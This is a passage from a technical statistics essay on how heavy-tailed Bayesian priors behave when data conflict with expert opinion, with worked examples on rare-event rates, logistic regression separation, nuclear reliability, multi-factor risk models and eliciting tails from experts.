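With two events, the log-Cauchy posterior still has a second peak near 0.0012, but that peak contains less than 0.1% of the probability. With three events, the lower peak is gone. The lognormal estimate of 0.23 is now a compromise in the sense used so far. At that rate, the probability of three or more events in a year is about 0.2%, and the prior gave rates that high a probability of about one in 20,000. If the three events share a cause, the row for one event is the better guide.

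### How many events a Pareto tail removes

The double exponential column is an exact case of a more general rule. A Pareto upper tail with index a becomes exp(−aη) on the log-rate, and multiplying it by the likelihood gives

exp((x − a)η − Te^η)

This is the likelihood for x − a events in the same exposure, so the tail effectively removes *a* events from the record. With *a* = 1, the peak is at 2 a year for three events and 1 a year for two, as in the table.

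If x is greater than a, the posterior has a peak at (x − a)/T, provided this rate is in the Pareto part of the prior. If x is less than a, the product falls throughout the tail and the posterior stays near the body of the prior. A single event can therefore move the estimate away from the prior only if a is below 1. Even then the prior has a bounded influence, because it moves the peak from 1/T to (1 − a)/T.

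When *a* = 1, the posterior after one event has a plateau, because the likelihood rises in proportion to λ and the prior falls in the same proportion. In the example, about 34% of the posterior lies between 0.001 and 0.01, 32% between 0.01 and 0.1, 27% above 0.1, and 7% below the prior median. An analyst who reported the peak would give 0.001, although nearly all of the probability is above it.

A similar limit applies to any prior for which the average of λ^x is finite. If x events occur in ever shorter exposures, the observed rate grows without bound but the estimate levels off, as it did with the lognormal prior in the earlier Poisson example.

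One event (x = 1) can move the estimate without limit only if the prior mean of the rate is infinite. An analyst who finds an infinite mean unacceptable must accept a limit on how far one event can move the estimate, and might choose that limit in advance.

### A long clean record and the lower tail

The prior's upper tail determines how the posterior changes after unexpected events, and its lower tail determines how the posterior changes when expected events don't occur.

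In a second invented example, the prior median is 0.1 events a year, with a 90% range from 0.01 to 1, and no events are recorded in 1,000 years. At the prior median we would expect 100 events, so the conflict is severe. The table compares three priors with this median and range.

| Prior | Posterior mean | Posterior median | 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 0.0021 | 0.0018 | 0.0005 |
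| Student-t on the log-rate, d = 4 | 0.0008 | 0.0004 | 0.000003 |
| Log-Cauchy | 0.0002 | 0.000005 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

Under the log-Cauchy prior, 5% of the posterior probability lies below about 10⁻⁴⁴ events a year. The universe is only about 10¹⁰ years old, so we can't conceive of any evidence about such rates, and no expert could have a meaningful opinion about them.

This result comes entirely from the tail of the prior. The clean record cuts the prior off about 4.9 units below its median on the log-rate scale. Below the cut, the posterior keeps the prior's shape. For a density with credence c, the share of the remaining probability that lies more than k times as far from the centre as the cut is k to the power −(c − 1). For the Cauchy this is 1/k, so 5% lies more than 20 times as far out, which is 98 units or about 43 factors of ten. Each further tenfold increase in the length of the clean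 record lowers the 5% quantile by about 20 more factors of ten. For the t with 4 degrees of freedom the share is k to the power −4, so 5% lies more than 2.1 times as far out.

The posterior mean also depends on the lower tail, though less strongly. The formula for the effective number of events still holds for a record with no events, as long as the prior density of the log-rate falls to zero at both ends. By this formula, the lognormal prior adds 2.1 events to the empty record, the t adds 0.8 and the log-Cauchy adds 0.2. The means in the table are these numbers divided by 1,000.

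The lognormal's light lower tail does little harm here. If the rate is 0.0021 a year, a 1,000-year record has a 12% chance of containing no events, so the estimate is consistent with the data. The tail's influence also grows slowly with the length of the record. Even when the record is long enough that the prior median implies 3,800 events, the lognormal adds fewer than four events. A light upper tail does far more harm. In the first example, it held the estimate at 0.23 a year when three events had just occurred.

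The two tails therefore need separate choices, which Andrade and O'Hagan's theory allows. An analyst can join the lower half of a lognormal to the upper half of a log-Cauchy at their common median. In the second example, this prior gives the same answers as the lognormal, because the clean record eliminates the upper half. In the first example, three events give a peak at 2.75, as with the log-Cauchy. The density jumps at the join because the Cauchy half is higher there, but an analyst can smooth the jump without changing either tail.

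One argument for a heavy lower tail is that the event might be impossible because the feared mechanism does not exist, in which case the rate is zero. The log-Cauchy prior in the second example gives a probability of 1% to rates below one in a million years, and the clean record raises it to 43%. If the expert believes the event might be impossible, it is better to give a rate of zero its own prior probability. If that probability is 1% and the lognormal prior covers the remaining 99%, the clean record raises the probability that the event is impossible to 89%.

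This answer depends almost entirely on the 1%, which the expert supplied and we can't check against the data. The log-Cauchy prior contains a similar assumption, but in its tail, where the expert who supplied a median and a range would never see it. The expert can at least dispute an explicit probability placed on zero.

### Perfect separation and the retreat from the Cauchy

The same one-sided likelihood appears in *logistic regression*, which models the log-odds of an event as a constant plus a weighted sum of predictors. The outcomes are *separated* if some combination of the predictors divides the cases with events from those without. The likelihood then keeps rising or levels off as a coefficient goes to infinity, so no finite value fits best.

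In 2008 Andrew Gelman and colleagues recommended independent Cauchy priors on the coefficients as a default, with a scale of 2.5 for predictors and 10 for the constant. The heavy tails leave large coefficients nearly unchanged, and the prior keeps the estimates finite when the outcomes are separated. Gelman and colleagues reported the peak of the posterior. In *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression*, Ghosh, Li and Mitra (2015) asked whether the posterior mean exists.

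They proved that under these priors the posterior mean of a coefficient exists unless its predictor is a solitary separator, meaning that it separates the outcomes on its own. In that case the likelihood doesn't fall to zero as the coefficient grows in one direction, so the posterior keeps the Cauchy prior's tail on that side, which is too heavy for the mean to exist. The posterior mean always exists under a normal prior or a Student-t prior with more than one degree of freedom, because those priors have finite means and the likelihood cannot exceed 1.

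When a record has no events, the constant term alone separates the outcomes, under Ghosh and colleagues' definition. A Cauchy prior on the log-odds therefore leaves the log-odds with no posterior mean. The probability still has a posterior mean, so an analyst who reports only that mean won't notice the problem.

Whether a coefficient has a posterior mean can depend on how the analyst codes the predictor. In one example with 100 cases, the first 25 had no event and the other 75 did. A predictor that is 0 for the first 50 cases and 1 for the last 50 is a solitary separator, and its coefficient has no posterior mean. If the analyst subtracts the predictor's average, so that its values are −0.5 and 0.5, the posterior mean exists.

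A posterior mean can exist and still be implausible. Ghosh and colleagues used 22 yes-or-no features of heart scans to predict whether cardiologists called each scan abnormal. They fitted the model to 80 patients and tested it on 187 others. The table gives the posterior means of the coefficients for the two features involved in separation.

| Prior | First feature | Second feature | Wrong predictions |
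|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy | 10.02 | 5.57 | 27.3% |
| Student-t, d = 7 | 3.24 | 1.68 | 25.7% |
| Normal | 2.73 | 1.43 | 25.1% |

With a coefficient of 10.02, the first feature multiplies the odds of an abnormal scan by about 22,000, while a coefficient of 2.73 multiplies them by 15. A sample of 80 patients is too small to establish the larger figure. Ghosh and colleagues recommend normal priors as the default when outcomes are separated, or a t prior with 7 degrees of freedom if robustness is a concern. A second data set, on diabetes, had no separation, and the choice of prior made practically no difference.

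The predictions are weaker evidence than the coefficients, because the gap between 27.3% and 25.1% is only four patients out of 187. The three priors also had the same scale instead of the same quartiles, so the Cauchy's interquartile range was about one and a half times the normal's. That must account for some of the difference in the coefficients, but it can't explain why the posterior mean doesn't exist under the Cauchy prior.

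Gelman has since dropped the Cauchy as his first choice of default prior. Commenting on the work by Ghosh and colleagues in 2015, he wrote that a Cauchy can still be fine as a weakly informative prior, but that he did not expect huge coefficients in recent applications, so a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 would often make more sense to him. He based this on what he knew about the size of the effects, and an analyst also needs such knowledge to choose a lower tail for a rate.

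### How other fields handle sparse counts

Medical researchers often combine a few small trials in which a side effect was so rare that one group, or both, had no cases. *Meta-analysis of few studies involving rare events* (2018) recommends a light-tailed prior for such trials, a normal distribution on the log odds ratio with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.82. This prior puts 95% probability on odds ratios between 1/250 and 250. The paper supports this choice with estimated effects from 37,773 meta-analyses in the Cochrane database, a large collection of medical reviews.

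The prior is very wide in the middle, so it hardly affects trials with enough cases, but its tails strongly affect the result when the data can't limit the effect. Suppose the treated group has no cases, and the likelihood is roughly flat over all odds ratios below 1 and rules out those above 1. The posterior is then approximately the lower half of the prior. Under the normal prior, 1% of the posterior lies below an odds ratio of about 1/1,400. Under a Cauchy prior with the same 95% range, 1% lies below about one trillionth.

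The 37,773 earlier results in the Cochrane data show how large the effects of medical treatments tend to be, so a light-tailed prior is defensible there. Few other fields have that many results to check a prior against, and the Cochrane data do not help estimate the rate of an event that has never happened.

Analysts of nuclear power plants have worked with sparse counts for decades. They estimate how often pumps, valves and generators fail by combining industry-wide experience with one plant's record, which may contain no failures. A popular prior fixes the mean failure rate and is otherwise as vague as possible, which gives a gamma distribution with shape 0.5. If the mean is 0.001 a year, three events in one year raise the estimate to 3.5/501, or about 0.007. The prior's light upper tail holds the estimate down as the lognormal's does, but more strongly. Analysts have compared this prior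 with mixtures of gamma distributions and with a Cauchy prior on the log-rate.

*Discrepancy in the Results Generated from Bayesian Update of Lognormal Distributions* (Lin and Johnson, 2016) compares two methods that nuclear risk software uses to update the same lognormal prior. The first divides the distribution into about 100 bins and updates the probability of each. The second replaces the lognormal with a gamma distribution that has the same mean and variance, so the update takes only simple arithmetic. In the test cases, the prior mean is 10 failures per million hours and the 95% quantile is ten times the median, so the prior has the same width on the log scale as the lognormals in the invented examples. The table gives some of the posterior means, in failures per million hours.

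| Record | Lognormal in bins | Matched gamma |
|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 10,000 hours | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| 0 failures in 1 million hours | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| 0 failures in 10 million hours | 0.17 | 0.016 |
| 1 failure in 10 hours | 65 | 71 |
| 2 failures in 10 hours | 226 | 132 |

The two methods nearly agree when the record is consistent with the prior, but in these rows they differ by up to a factor of ten when it isn't. The problem also arises with real components, such as a gas turbine that had run for 493 hours without failing. The lognormal prior gave it a failure rate almost five times as high as the gamma prior did.

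Most of the gap for clean records is a real difference between the two priors, although Lin and Johnson attribute the gaps to numerical errors in the binning and the conversion. The matched gamma has a shape of 0.164, so it adds 0.16 events to a clean record, while the lognormal adds between one and two. Its 5% quantile is less than one millionth of a failure per million hours, compared with 0.38 for the lognormal. The mean and variance depend mainly on the upper part of the distribution, so matching them fixes that part. The gamma formula then determines the lower tail, which an analyst who converts the prior for convenience replaces without choosing to.

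The binning causes errors in the most extreme cases. For a billion hours of operation, the binned method gives 0.035 failures per million hours, the value of the lowest bin, whether there were no failures, one or two. With no failures, the exact answer is about 0.004. At the other end, two failures in 10 hours should give about 490 under the lognormal, but the table gives 226 because the bins stop too soon. A heavy-tailed prior would make this worse, since it has more probability beyond any fixed set of bins.

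Lin and Johnson recommend that every program for such updates warn the user when the record doesn't fit the prior. One of the two programs they examined returns a posterior mean with no graph of the prior or the data. When the record contains no events, however, a warning can't show which answer is right, since both priors are consistent with what happened. *Specifying Prior Distributions in Reliability Applications* (2022) examines two data sets with three failures each, under three noninformative priors. Even with three failures, the Bayesian estimate of the share of units that will have failed by a given time does not always agree well with an estimate made directly from the failures.

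## Models with several elicited quantities

So far, each record has concerned the same rate that the expert described. Many risk models instead calculate a rate by multiplying several elicited factors, such as how often an operation takes place, how often it goes wrong, and how often the safeguards then fail. A record of accidents is evidence only about their product. If the record contradicts the product, at least one factor is wrong, and the tails of the priors determine which factor the analysis revises.

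### Which factor absorbs the surprise

In an invented example, the median estimates are that an industry carries out 100,000 operations a year (factor A), that one in 1,000 goes wrong (factor B), and that the safeguards fail in one in 10,000 of those cases (factor C). The product of these medians is 0.01 accidents a year.

On the log scale, the factors add. Let a, b and c be the distances of log A, log B and log C from their prior medians, and let D be the distance of the log of the true accident rate from the log of 0.01. Then

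a + b + c = D

With natural logarithms, D = 3 means the true rate is about 20 times the central estimate, and D = 6 means about 400 times. Suppose a and b have normal priors with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8, and c has a Student-t prior with 4 degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.91, which gives it the same quartiles as a normal with standard deviation 1. A long record then determines the total almost exactly.

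This is the location problem x = θ + e again, with D as the observation, c as the parameter, and a + b as the error. The error is normal with variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so each pull calculated earlier for this t prior is the part of the surprise that falls on A and B together. A and B share that part in proportion to the variances of a and b. The table gives the posterior mean of each log-factor, expressed as a multiplier of the factor's median.

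| True rate relative to the central estimate | Prior for C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 times | Normal | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 2.7 times | Student-t | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 20 times | Normal | 1.7 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 20 times | Student-t | 1.5 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| 400 times | Normal | 2.9 | 6.8 | 20 |
| 400 times | Student-t | 1.4 | 1.8 | 167 |

With three normal priors, 18% of the surprise on the log scale falls on A, 32% on B and 50% on C, however large the surprise is. These percentages are each factor's share of the total variance of 2. With a t prior on C, the combined share of A and B drops from about half to 39% when the rate is 20 times the estimate, and to 15% when it is 400 times. By Dawid's theorem, this share approaches zero as the surprise grows. At 400 times, the posterior standard deviation of log A is 0.62, slightly more than the prior's 0.60, so the analyst has learned almost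 nothing about A from the accident record.

The estimated accident rate is the same under both priors, because the record determines it. The estimates differ when the analyst reuses the factors for another industry with the same number of operations and the same share that go wrong, but different safeguards. After a 400-fold surprise, the normal model multiplies the estimate for the new industry by 20, and the model with the t prior multiplies it by 2.4.

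A t prior should therefore go on the factor that the analyst trusts least. Suppose B also had a t prior, with the same degrees of freedom as C's. In the limit of large conflict between prior and data, one of the two factors would account for nearly all of the conflict, and the odds between them would depend on the ratio of their scales raised to the power of the degrees of freedom. With 4 degrees of freedom, if B's scale were half of C's, the odds would be 16 to 1 that C was the factor that was wrong.

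Even a large surprise can leave the posterior far from that limit. With equal scales and a 400-fold surprise, the posterior density where B and C are each wrong by a factor of 20 is about two thirds of the density where only one is wrong, by a factor of 400. The posterior therefore only slightly favors one huge error over two large ones.

The spread of the priors also matters. If c had the narrow Cauchy prior used earlier, with a scale of 0.01, A and B would absorb almost all of a surprise of D = 2, and C would absorb more than half only once D reached about 4. The accident record can also be wrong. Its error is a fourth term in the sum. If that error has the heaviest tail, a large surprise leaves all three factors where the expert put them.

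Statisticians use the same construction to combine a new trial with an earlier one. *Large Sample Inference with Dynamic Information Borrowing* (2025) treats the earlier result as the sum of the true effect, a conflict term and sampling error. With a normal prior on the conflict term, the earlier trial keeps the same weight however strongly the two disagree. If the trials are equally large and the conflict term has the same variance as the sampling error, the estimate always lies one third of the way from the new result to the earlier one. With a t prior, the analysis discards the earlier result as the distance between the two grows.

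### Independent tails and shared tails

The priors on elicited quantities can have heavy tails separately or jointly. Independent t priors give each quantity its own unknown variance. A *multivariate t* prior multiplies the variances of all the quantities by one shared unknown number. If one quantity is far from the center of its prior, the shared number is probably large, which loosens the priors on all the others.

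Under a multivariate t prior, data that conflict with the prior on one quantity also weaken the prior on the others, which does not happen with independent t priors. Suppose two quantities have t priors centred at 0, with 4 degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.91, and each is observed once with error variance 1. The first observation is 20 and the second is 1. Independent priors move the second estimate by 0.51, the same as without the first observation. A multivariate t prior moves it by only 0.015, because the conflict over the first quantity almost removes the prior's influence on both.

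In the accident example, the shared tail fails in a different way. If a, b and c have a multivariate t prior, the shares are 18%, 32% and 50%, the same as with normal priors. This is because the priors are normal for any given value of the shared number, and that number cancels out of the shares. For a 400-fold surprise, however, the posterior standard deviation of log C is about 1.9 instead of 0.7. An analyst who replaces a joint normal prior with a joint t prior, expecting the weakest factor to absorb most of the surprise, gets the same estimates with wider intervals.

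A shared tail makes sense if a mistake in one quantity is evidence of mistakes in the others, for example when one expert derived them all from the same flawed theory. If the quantities come from separate experts or separate data, independent tails are more appropriate.

Anthony O'Hagan and Huiling Le showed in 1994 that with two parameters the outcome can also depend on the direction of the conflict. If the parameters have independent t priors with 4 degrees of freedom each, the joint density at distance r from the centre falls like r⁻⁵ when only one parameter moves away, and like r⁻¹⁰ when both move equally. A two-dimensional t density with 4 degrees of freedom falls like r⁻⁶ in every direction. A likelihood that falls like r⁻⁷ in every direction therefore overrides the independent priors if the conflict concerns one parameter, but the priors override it if the conflict concerns both equally.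 It overrides the two-dimensional t in either case.

Correlated quantities are harder to handle. Hamura, Irie and Sugasawa (2025), in *Outlier-Robust Bayesian Multivariate Analysis with Correlation-Intact Sandwich Mixture*, study observations in which only some components may be outliers. They call it unreasonable that the multivariate t uses one scale for all components, because an observation's components are rarely all outliers at once. They instead give each component its own random multiplier and leave the size of the correlations unchanged.

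Hamura and colleagues prove that an outlying component loses all its influence if the multipliers have tails heavier than any power and can be negative as well as positive. Negative values are needed because an outlier's sign can otherwise give information about the other components. Suppose two components have a positive correlation and the first is very large and positive. If its multiplier must be positive, the normal variable behind it must be positive too, and the correlation then makes a positive value of the second component more likely. This information disappears if the multiplier is equally likely to be positive or negative. The theorems concern outliers in data, and nobody in this line of work seems to have proved the corresponding result for correlated elicited priors.

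### Wrong centre or too narrow

Gagnon tested his distinction between a misplaced centre and an overconfident prior in linear regression, where the outcome is a weighted sum of predictors plus an error with unknown standard deviation σ. Each weight, or *coefficient*, has an independent prior with centre μ and scale σ/λ, so a larger λ means the expert is more confident. He represents a misplaced centre by moving μ away while λ stays fixed, and overconfidence by increasing λ while μ stays fixed at a wrong value.

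He compared a Student-t prior with two priors that keep the normal density in the middle and replace only its tails. Here z is the distance from the centre in units of the prior's scale, and φ is the standard normal density.

The *log-Pareto-tailed normal* equals φ(z) up to a point τ. Beyond it, the density is

φ(τ) × (τ/|z|) × (log τ/log|z|)^θ

If the normal part contains 95% of the probability, τ is 1.96 and θ is about 4.1.

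The *constant-tailed normal* equals φ(z) for |z| up to κ and φ(κ) beyond that. Gagnon recommends κ = 2.33, because ±2.33 encloses 98% of a normal distribution. The constant tails make the total probability infinite, so the prior is *improper*, but it can still give a valid posterior if the data are informative enough.

Gagnon presents most of his simulation results as graphs, but the pulls are easy to calculate if the error standard deviation is known. The table gives them for four priors whose scale equals the standard error of the data, whereas the priors in the earlier comparison had the same quartiles. Distances and pulls are in standard errors.

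| Distance between prior and data | Normal | Student-t, d = 4 | Log-Pareto tails | Constant tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.09 | 1.49 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.86 | 0.74 | Less than 0.001 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0 |

The log-Pareto prior behaves most like the normal when there is no conflict, but at a distance of 3 it has as much influence as the normal. Gagnon's simulations show the same trade-off. The more a heavy-tailed prior resembles the normal, the farther away the data must be before its influence starts to fall, and the larger that influence is at its peak. Gagnon judged 4 degrees of freedom, 95% and 98% to be good compromises for the three families.

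As the prior centre μ moves away from the data, a Student-t prior stops influencing the location of the coefficient but still affects the error scale σ, because the prior's own scale is σ/λ. Far from its centre, a t density with d degrees of freedom has a height proportional to the d-th power of its scale. Each conflicting prior therefore multiplies the posterior density by σ^d, which favours larger values of σ and widens the intervals for every coefficient. Log-Pareto tails have no such effect, because their height far out hardly depends on the scale. Constant tails multiply the posterior density by 1/σ, which narrows the intervals slightly.

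Gagnon's simulation had 100 observations with standardised variables. The estimate of the coefficient from the data was 0, with a standard error of about 0.1, and he moved the prior's centre from 0 to 2. With the centre at 2, a normal prior gives a posterior mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of about 0.12, a result that neither the prior nor the data supports. Under the t prior, the limiting distribution of σ² is an inverse-gamma with shape 47, compared with 49 under log-Pareto tails. That difference raises the variance of the coefficient by only about 4%. With 20 observations and three conflicting t priors, the same kind of calculation gives a variance several times too large. The trace left by conflicting t priors therefore matters for models with many elicited inputs and few data.

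**An overconfident prior.** In the other simulation, the prior's centre stayed at 0.5, five standard errors from the data, while λ rose from almost 0 to 2. At λ = 2 the prior carries as much information as 400 observations, and the normal prior gives an estimate of 0.40. A direct calculation with σ known gives about 0.14 under the t prior and practically 0 under constant tails.

Gagnon classes the t and log-Pareto priors as ineffective against this mistake, and he is right when the overconfidence is extreme. At λ = 2, however, the t prior still removes about two thirds of the error that the normal prior causes. It fails when the expert is far more confident, and at λ = 20 more than 95% of the posterior lies close to 0.5, although the data are five standard errors away. Similarly, in the earlier example of a narrow Cauchy prior and an observation four standard errors away, cutting the scale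 from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the posterior probability near the prior's centre from 35% to about 84%.

Any prior with total probability one eventually puts all of its probability at its centre if its scale shrinks while its shape stays the same, and the data then can't change the conclusion. Gagnon describes the log-Pareto prior as partly rejected in this limit, with a factor of 1/|β − μ| remaining, where β is the coefficient. But the area under 1/|β − μ| is infinite near μ, so in the strict limit the posterior collects at μ here too. It does so very slowly, because the tail's height falls only with a power of log λ.

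Constant tails avoid this problem because their height rises in proportion to the height of the peak. With κ = 2.33, the prior density at the centre is only 15 times the density anywhere in the tails, however confident the expert claims to be. The drawback is that the total probability is infinite. Gagnon notes that these priors can't be used when there are more parameters than observations. They also fail when the record contains no events, because nothing then limits the posterior at very low rates. In the accident example, the record fixes only the sum of the three log-factors, so constant tails on all three would leave the posterior improper. Constant tails on C alone would work, because the normal priors on A and B limit the other directions.

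Another way to guard against overconfidence is the mixture prior that clinical statisticians use, which adds a vague component to the expert's prior. This works if the analyst sets the width of the vague component separately, so that it doesn't shrink with the expert's range. Suppose the vague component has a weight of 10% and a standard deviation of 10 standard errors, and the expert's component is practically a single point. If the data are three standard errors away, the posterior odds between the expert's value and the vague component are about even. If they are six standard errors away, the odds against the expert's value are about 600,000 to 1. Narrowing the expert's component further wouldn't change these figures. But doubling the width of the vague component would nearly double the odds in favour of the expert's value in both cases, so the analyst has to choose that width with care.

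### What the theorems cover

Gagnon proves his results for linear regression with priors on the coefficients that are independent given σ. With log-Pareto tails on all the priors, the conflicting priors lose their influence only if enough sources agree with each other. For a model with five coefficients, his condition requires at least 6 observations if one prior conflicts with the data and at least 14 if all five do. With constant tails, he needs only as many observations as coefficients and a prior on σ that gives very little probability to values near zero.

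These theorems assume that the centre and confidence of each prior are fixed numbers. They don't cover hierarchical models, which estimate these quantities, as in the baseball example where the players' group average and spread were unknown. They also don't cover priors with correlated coefficients, a case Gagnon leaves open because the outcome depends strongly on the form of the dependence. For hierarchical models, the support for heavy tails comes mainly from simulations such as Kadhem's and from individual data sets.

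*Generalised linear models*, such as logistic regression, extend regression to counts and probabilities. Gagnon believes that his theorems for log-Pareto tails also hold for these models, perhaps under slightly different assumptions, but he does not prove it. He says that the theorem for constant tails also holds whenever the limiting posterior is proper. This condition excludes many data sets on rare events, including those with no events or with separated outcomes.

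Many more proofs concern outliers in the data. Gagnon (2025), in *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models*, lists results for linear regression, generalised linear models (including *Robust heavy-tailed versions of generalized linear models with applications in actuarial science*, 2023), survival models and Student-t processes, which model unknown functions. His own theorem covers linear regression with almost any error distribution that has power or log-Pareto tails, and he extends the proof method to generalised linear models. He keeps the proof short by giving the coefficients normal or other light-tailed priors, which he assumes do not conflict with the bulk of the data. The theorem therefore doesn't cover cases where an elicited prior and some of the observations are both wrong.

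The 2025 result also sets a stricter limit on outliers than the rule of adding credences, which allows any share below half when the scale of the errors is known. When the scale is unknown, a larger scale for all the errors can also account for several outliers. For t errors with d degrees of freedom, the share of outliers must then be below about 1/(d + 1), which is 20% for d = 4 and 9% for d = 10. In an experiment with d = 10, Gagnon moved three of 20 observations away together, and the estimated slope followed them much as it did under normal errors. With log-Pareto tails, the limit is again half of the data.

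*Robust high-dimensional Bayesian regression with non-Gaussian errors under global–local shrinkage priors* (Arashi, 2026) states that under multivariate t errors a single outlier has no effect on the estimated coefficients in the limit, a claim that does not fit these results. It relies on the random weights behind the t distribution being log-regularly varying near zero, but their density behaves like a power there, so the condition fails. Hamura and colleagues state that t errors do not guarantee full robustness, and Gagnon shows that under t errors an outlier still affects the scale, so Arashi's claim needs another proof.

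Heavy tails also change what an analyst can learn from unlimited data. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) considers economic models that are slightly wrong and puts a prior on the model error. When that prior has thin tails and shrinks towards no error, the posterior concentrates on the parameter value at which the flawed model comes closest to the truth. When the prior is a multivariate t, the posterior does not concentrate, and in the limit the analyst is as uncertain as if that closest value were a single observation with t-distributed error. The accident example is similar. After a 400-fold surprise, log C has a posterior standard deviation of about 1.1 even if the accident rate is known exactly. More accident records would not reduce this uncertainty, but separate data on any one of the three factors would.

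## What experts can tell us about tails

In the accident example, the t prior on the safeguards determined which factor's estimate changed to account for the surprising data. But experts usually state only a median and a range. An analyst then fits a distribution to those numbers, and even a perfect fit can leave the tail undetermined.

### The same range under three tails

Suppose an expert gives a median and a symmetric 90% range, and let the unit of distance be the *half-range*, the distance from the median to either end of the range. A normal distribution with standard deviation 0.61, a Student-t with 4 degrees of freedom and scale 0.47, and a Cauchy with scale 0.16 all match the expert's statements.

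| | Normal | Student-t, d = 4 | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density at the end of the range | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.049 |
| Density at two half-ranges | 0.0029 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| Density at four half-ranges | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0005 | 0.0031 |
| Probability beyond two half-ranges | 0.1% | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| Probability beyond four half-ranges | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Distance from median to quartiles | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.16 |

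At two half-ranges the densities differ by a factor of about four, and at four half-ranges by a factor of about 12 million. For the expert who put a rate at 0.001 a year with a 90% range from 0.0001 to 0.01, two half-ranges above the median is 0.1 a year and four is 10 a year. The expert's median and range don't determine which column is right, so the analyst chooses the tail.

Given the last row, it may help to ask for the quartiles as well. The Cauchy puts half of its probability within 0.16 half-ranges of its center, which an expert could easily reject, but that wouldn't rule out all heavy-tailed priors. Gagnon's log-Pareto-tailed normal has the same density as the normal over the central 95% of its probability, so quantiles in that region can't be used to distinguish them. Yet four half-ranges from the center, its density is more than a million times the normal's.

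Experts also can't state quantiles precisely. Gosling (2008), in *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*, starts with a normal, a t with 5 degrees of freedom and a Cauchy that share the same quartiles, much like the four priors compared earlier. He then adds the 10% and 90% quantiles and allows each judgement an error of 2.5 percentage points in the probability and 0.05 in the value. He concludes that practically any symmetric distribution with one peak would still fit the judgements. A Cauchy with a scale of 0.54 only just stays within all five tolerances, yet it puts 11% probability on values more than 3 from the median, compared with 0.27% under the normal.

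Asking about more extreme quantiles doesn't solve the problem, because the judgements become harder. The normal's 99% quantile is at 1.41 in the table's units. The t gives values above that point a probability of 2%, and the Cauchy 3.5%. To tell the three distributions apart there, an expert would have to distinguish between probabilities of 1%, 2% and 3.5%, and Gosling expects the error in such judgements to grow farther out in the tail.

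### What elicitation software does with the tail

Statisticians at Sheffield developed a structured procedure for questioning experts, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. Oakley's *SHELF* (2026) provides software for it. Oakley's documentation of the fitting function, *Fit distributions to elicited probabilities*, describes normal, t, skew-normal, gamma, lognormal, log-t and beta distributions, and mirrored versions for quantities with an upper limit. The function adjusts each distribution to minimise the squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities.

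The user sets the degrees of freedom of the t and log-t distributions, with a default of 3, and the software does not estimate them from the judgements. The software names a best-fitting distribution, but that is weak evidence about the tails. With only three judgements, the best fit is likely to be the skew-normal, simply because it has three parameters to adjust. In an introductory example for SHELF, the best fit is the normal for one expert and a log-t with 3 degrees of freedom for the other, although any of the distributions would probably be adequate for either.

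One example in the documentation is a quantity that can't be negative, with a median of 30 and quartiles of 20 and 50. The fitted lognormal gives values above 1,000 a probability of less than one in a million, while the fitted log-t gives them about 0.5%. Analysts can exclude the log-t from the automatic choice, which matters if they need a mean, since a log-t has none.

Another approach is to treat the choice of distribution as uncertain. Oakley and O'Hagan (2007) object that fitting one convenient family forces the expert's beliefs into that family and ignores the many other distributions that fit the same statements. Gosling, O'Hagan and Oakley (2007), in *Nonparametric elicitation for heavy-tailed prior distributions*, treat elicitation as an inference problem for the *facilitator*, the person who questions the expert. The facilitator represents their initial beliefs about the shape of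 the expert's density with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves, and updates them with each judgement the expert gives. The expert can give judgements about the mean, the percentiles and the position of the peak.

The result is a range of possible densities instead of a single curve, so the facilitator can see how uncertain the tail is. But the expert has fixed only the total probability beyond the last stated percentile. The tail's shape beyond that point still comes mainly from the facilitator's starting beliefs, which need as much justification as a choice of degrees of freedom.

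### Asking what the expert would believe

O'Hagan and Pericchi propose a less direct question about the tail. The facilitator asks the expert to imagine data that flatly contradict the stated range, then asks whether they would believe the data, keep their original opinion, or suspend judgement until more evidence arrives. Experts make such decisions in their ordinary work, but few ever think about the density of a distribution four half-ranges from its median.

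The analyst can use the rule of credence to choose the tails of the prior and the errors from each answer. The source that the expert would believe gets the higher credence. If the expert would believe the data, the analyst might use a t prior with normal errors. If the expert would keep the original opinion, the analyst has to replace normal errors with heavier-tailed ones. If the expert would suspend judgement, the two credences should be equal.

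The facilitator can then ask how many independent reports that agree with each other would change the expert's mind. If the errors have credence 5 and the expert would resist one report but not two, the prior's credence lies between 5 and 10. That corresponds to a t distribution with between 5 and 8 degrees of freedom.

Whether the question works depends on how extreme the imagined data are. Suppose an instrument is practically exact when it works, but fails 1% of the time, and a failed reading is equally likely to be anywhere within ten half-ranges of the truth. The density of a failed reading is then 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, and the density of a correct reading is 0.99 times the prior density at the observed value. Dividing the second density by the first gives the odds that the reading is correct.

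| Reading | Normal prior | Student-t prior, d = 4 | Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two half-ranges from the median | 6 to 1 for the reading | 22 to 1 for | 25 to 1 for |
| Four half-ranges from the median | 2 million to 1 against | About even | 6 to 1 for |

At two half-ranges, an expert with any of the three priors should believe the instrument, so we can't learn about the tail from the answer. At four half-ranges, each prior implies a different answer. The facilitator therefore has to describe a conflict well outside the stated range.

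The answer also depends on how much the expert trusts the instrument. If the instrument failed only 0.1% of the time, the expert with the t prior would believe the reading at odds of about 10 to 1. An expert who says "I'd believe the data" may trust the instrument rather than doubt the prior, so the facilitator needs a separate estimate of how often the instrument fails.

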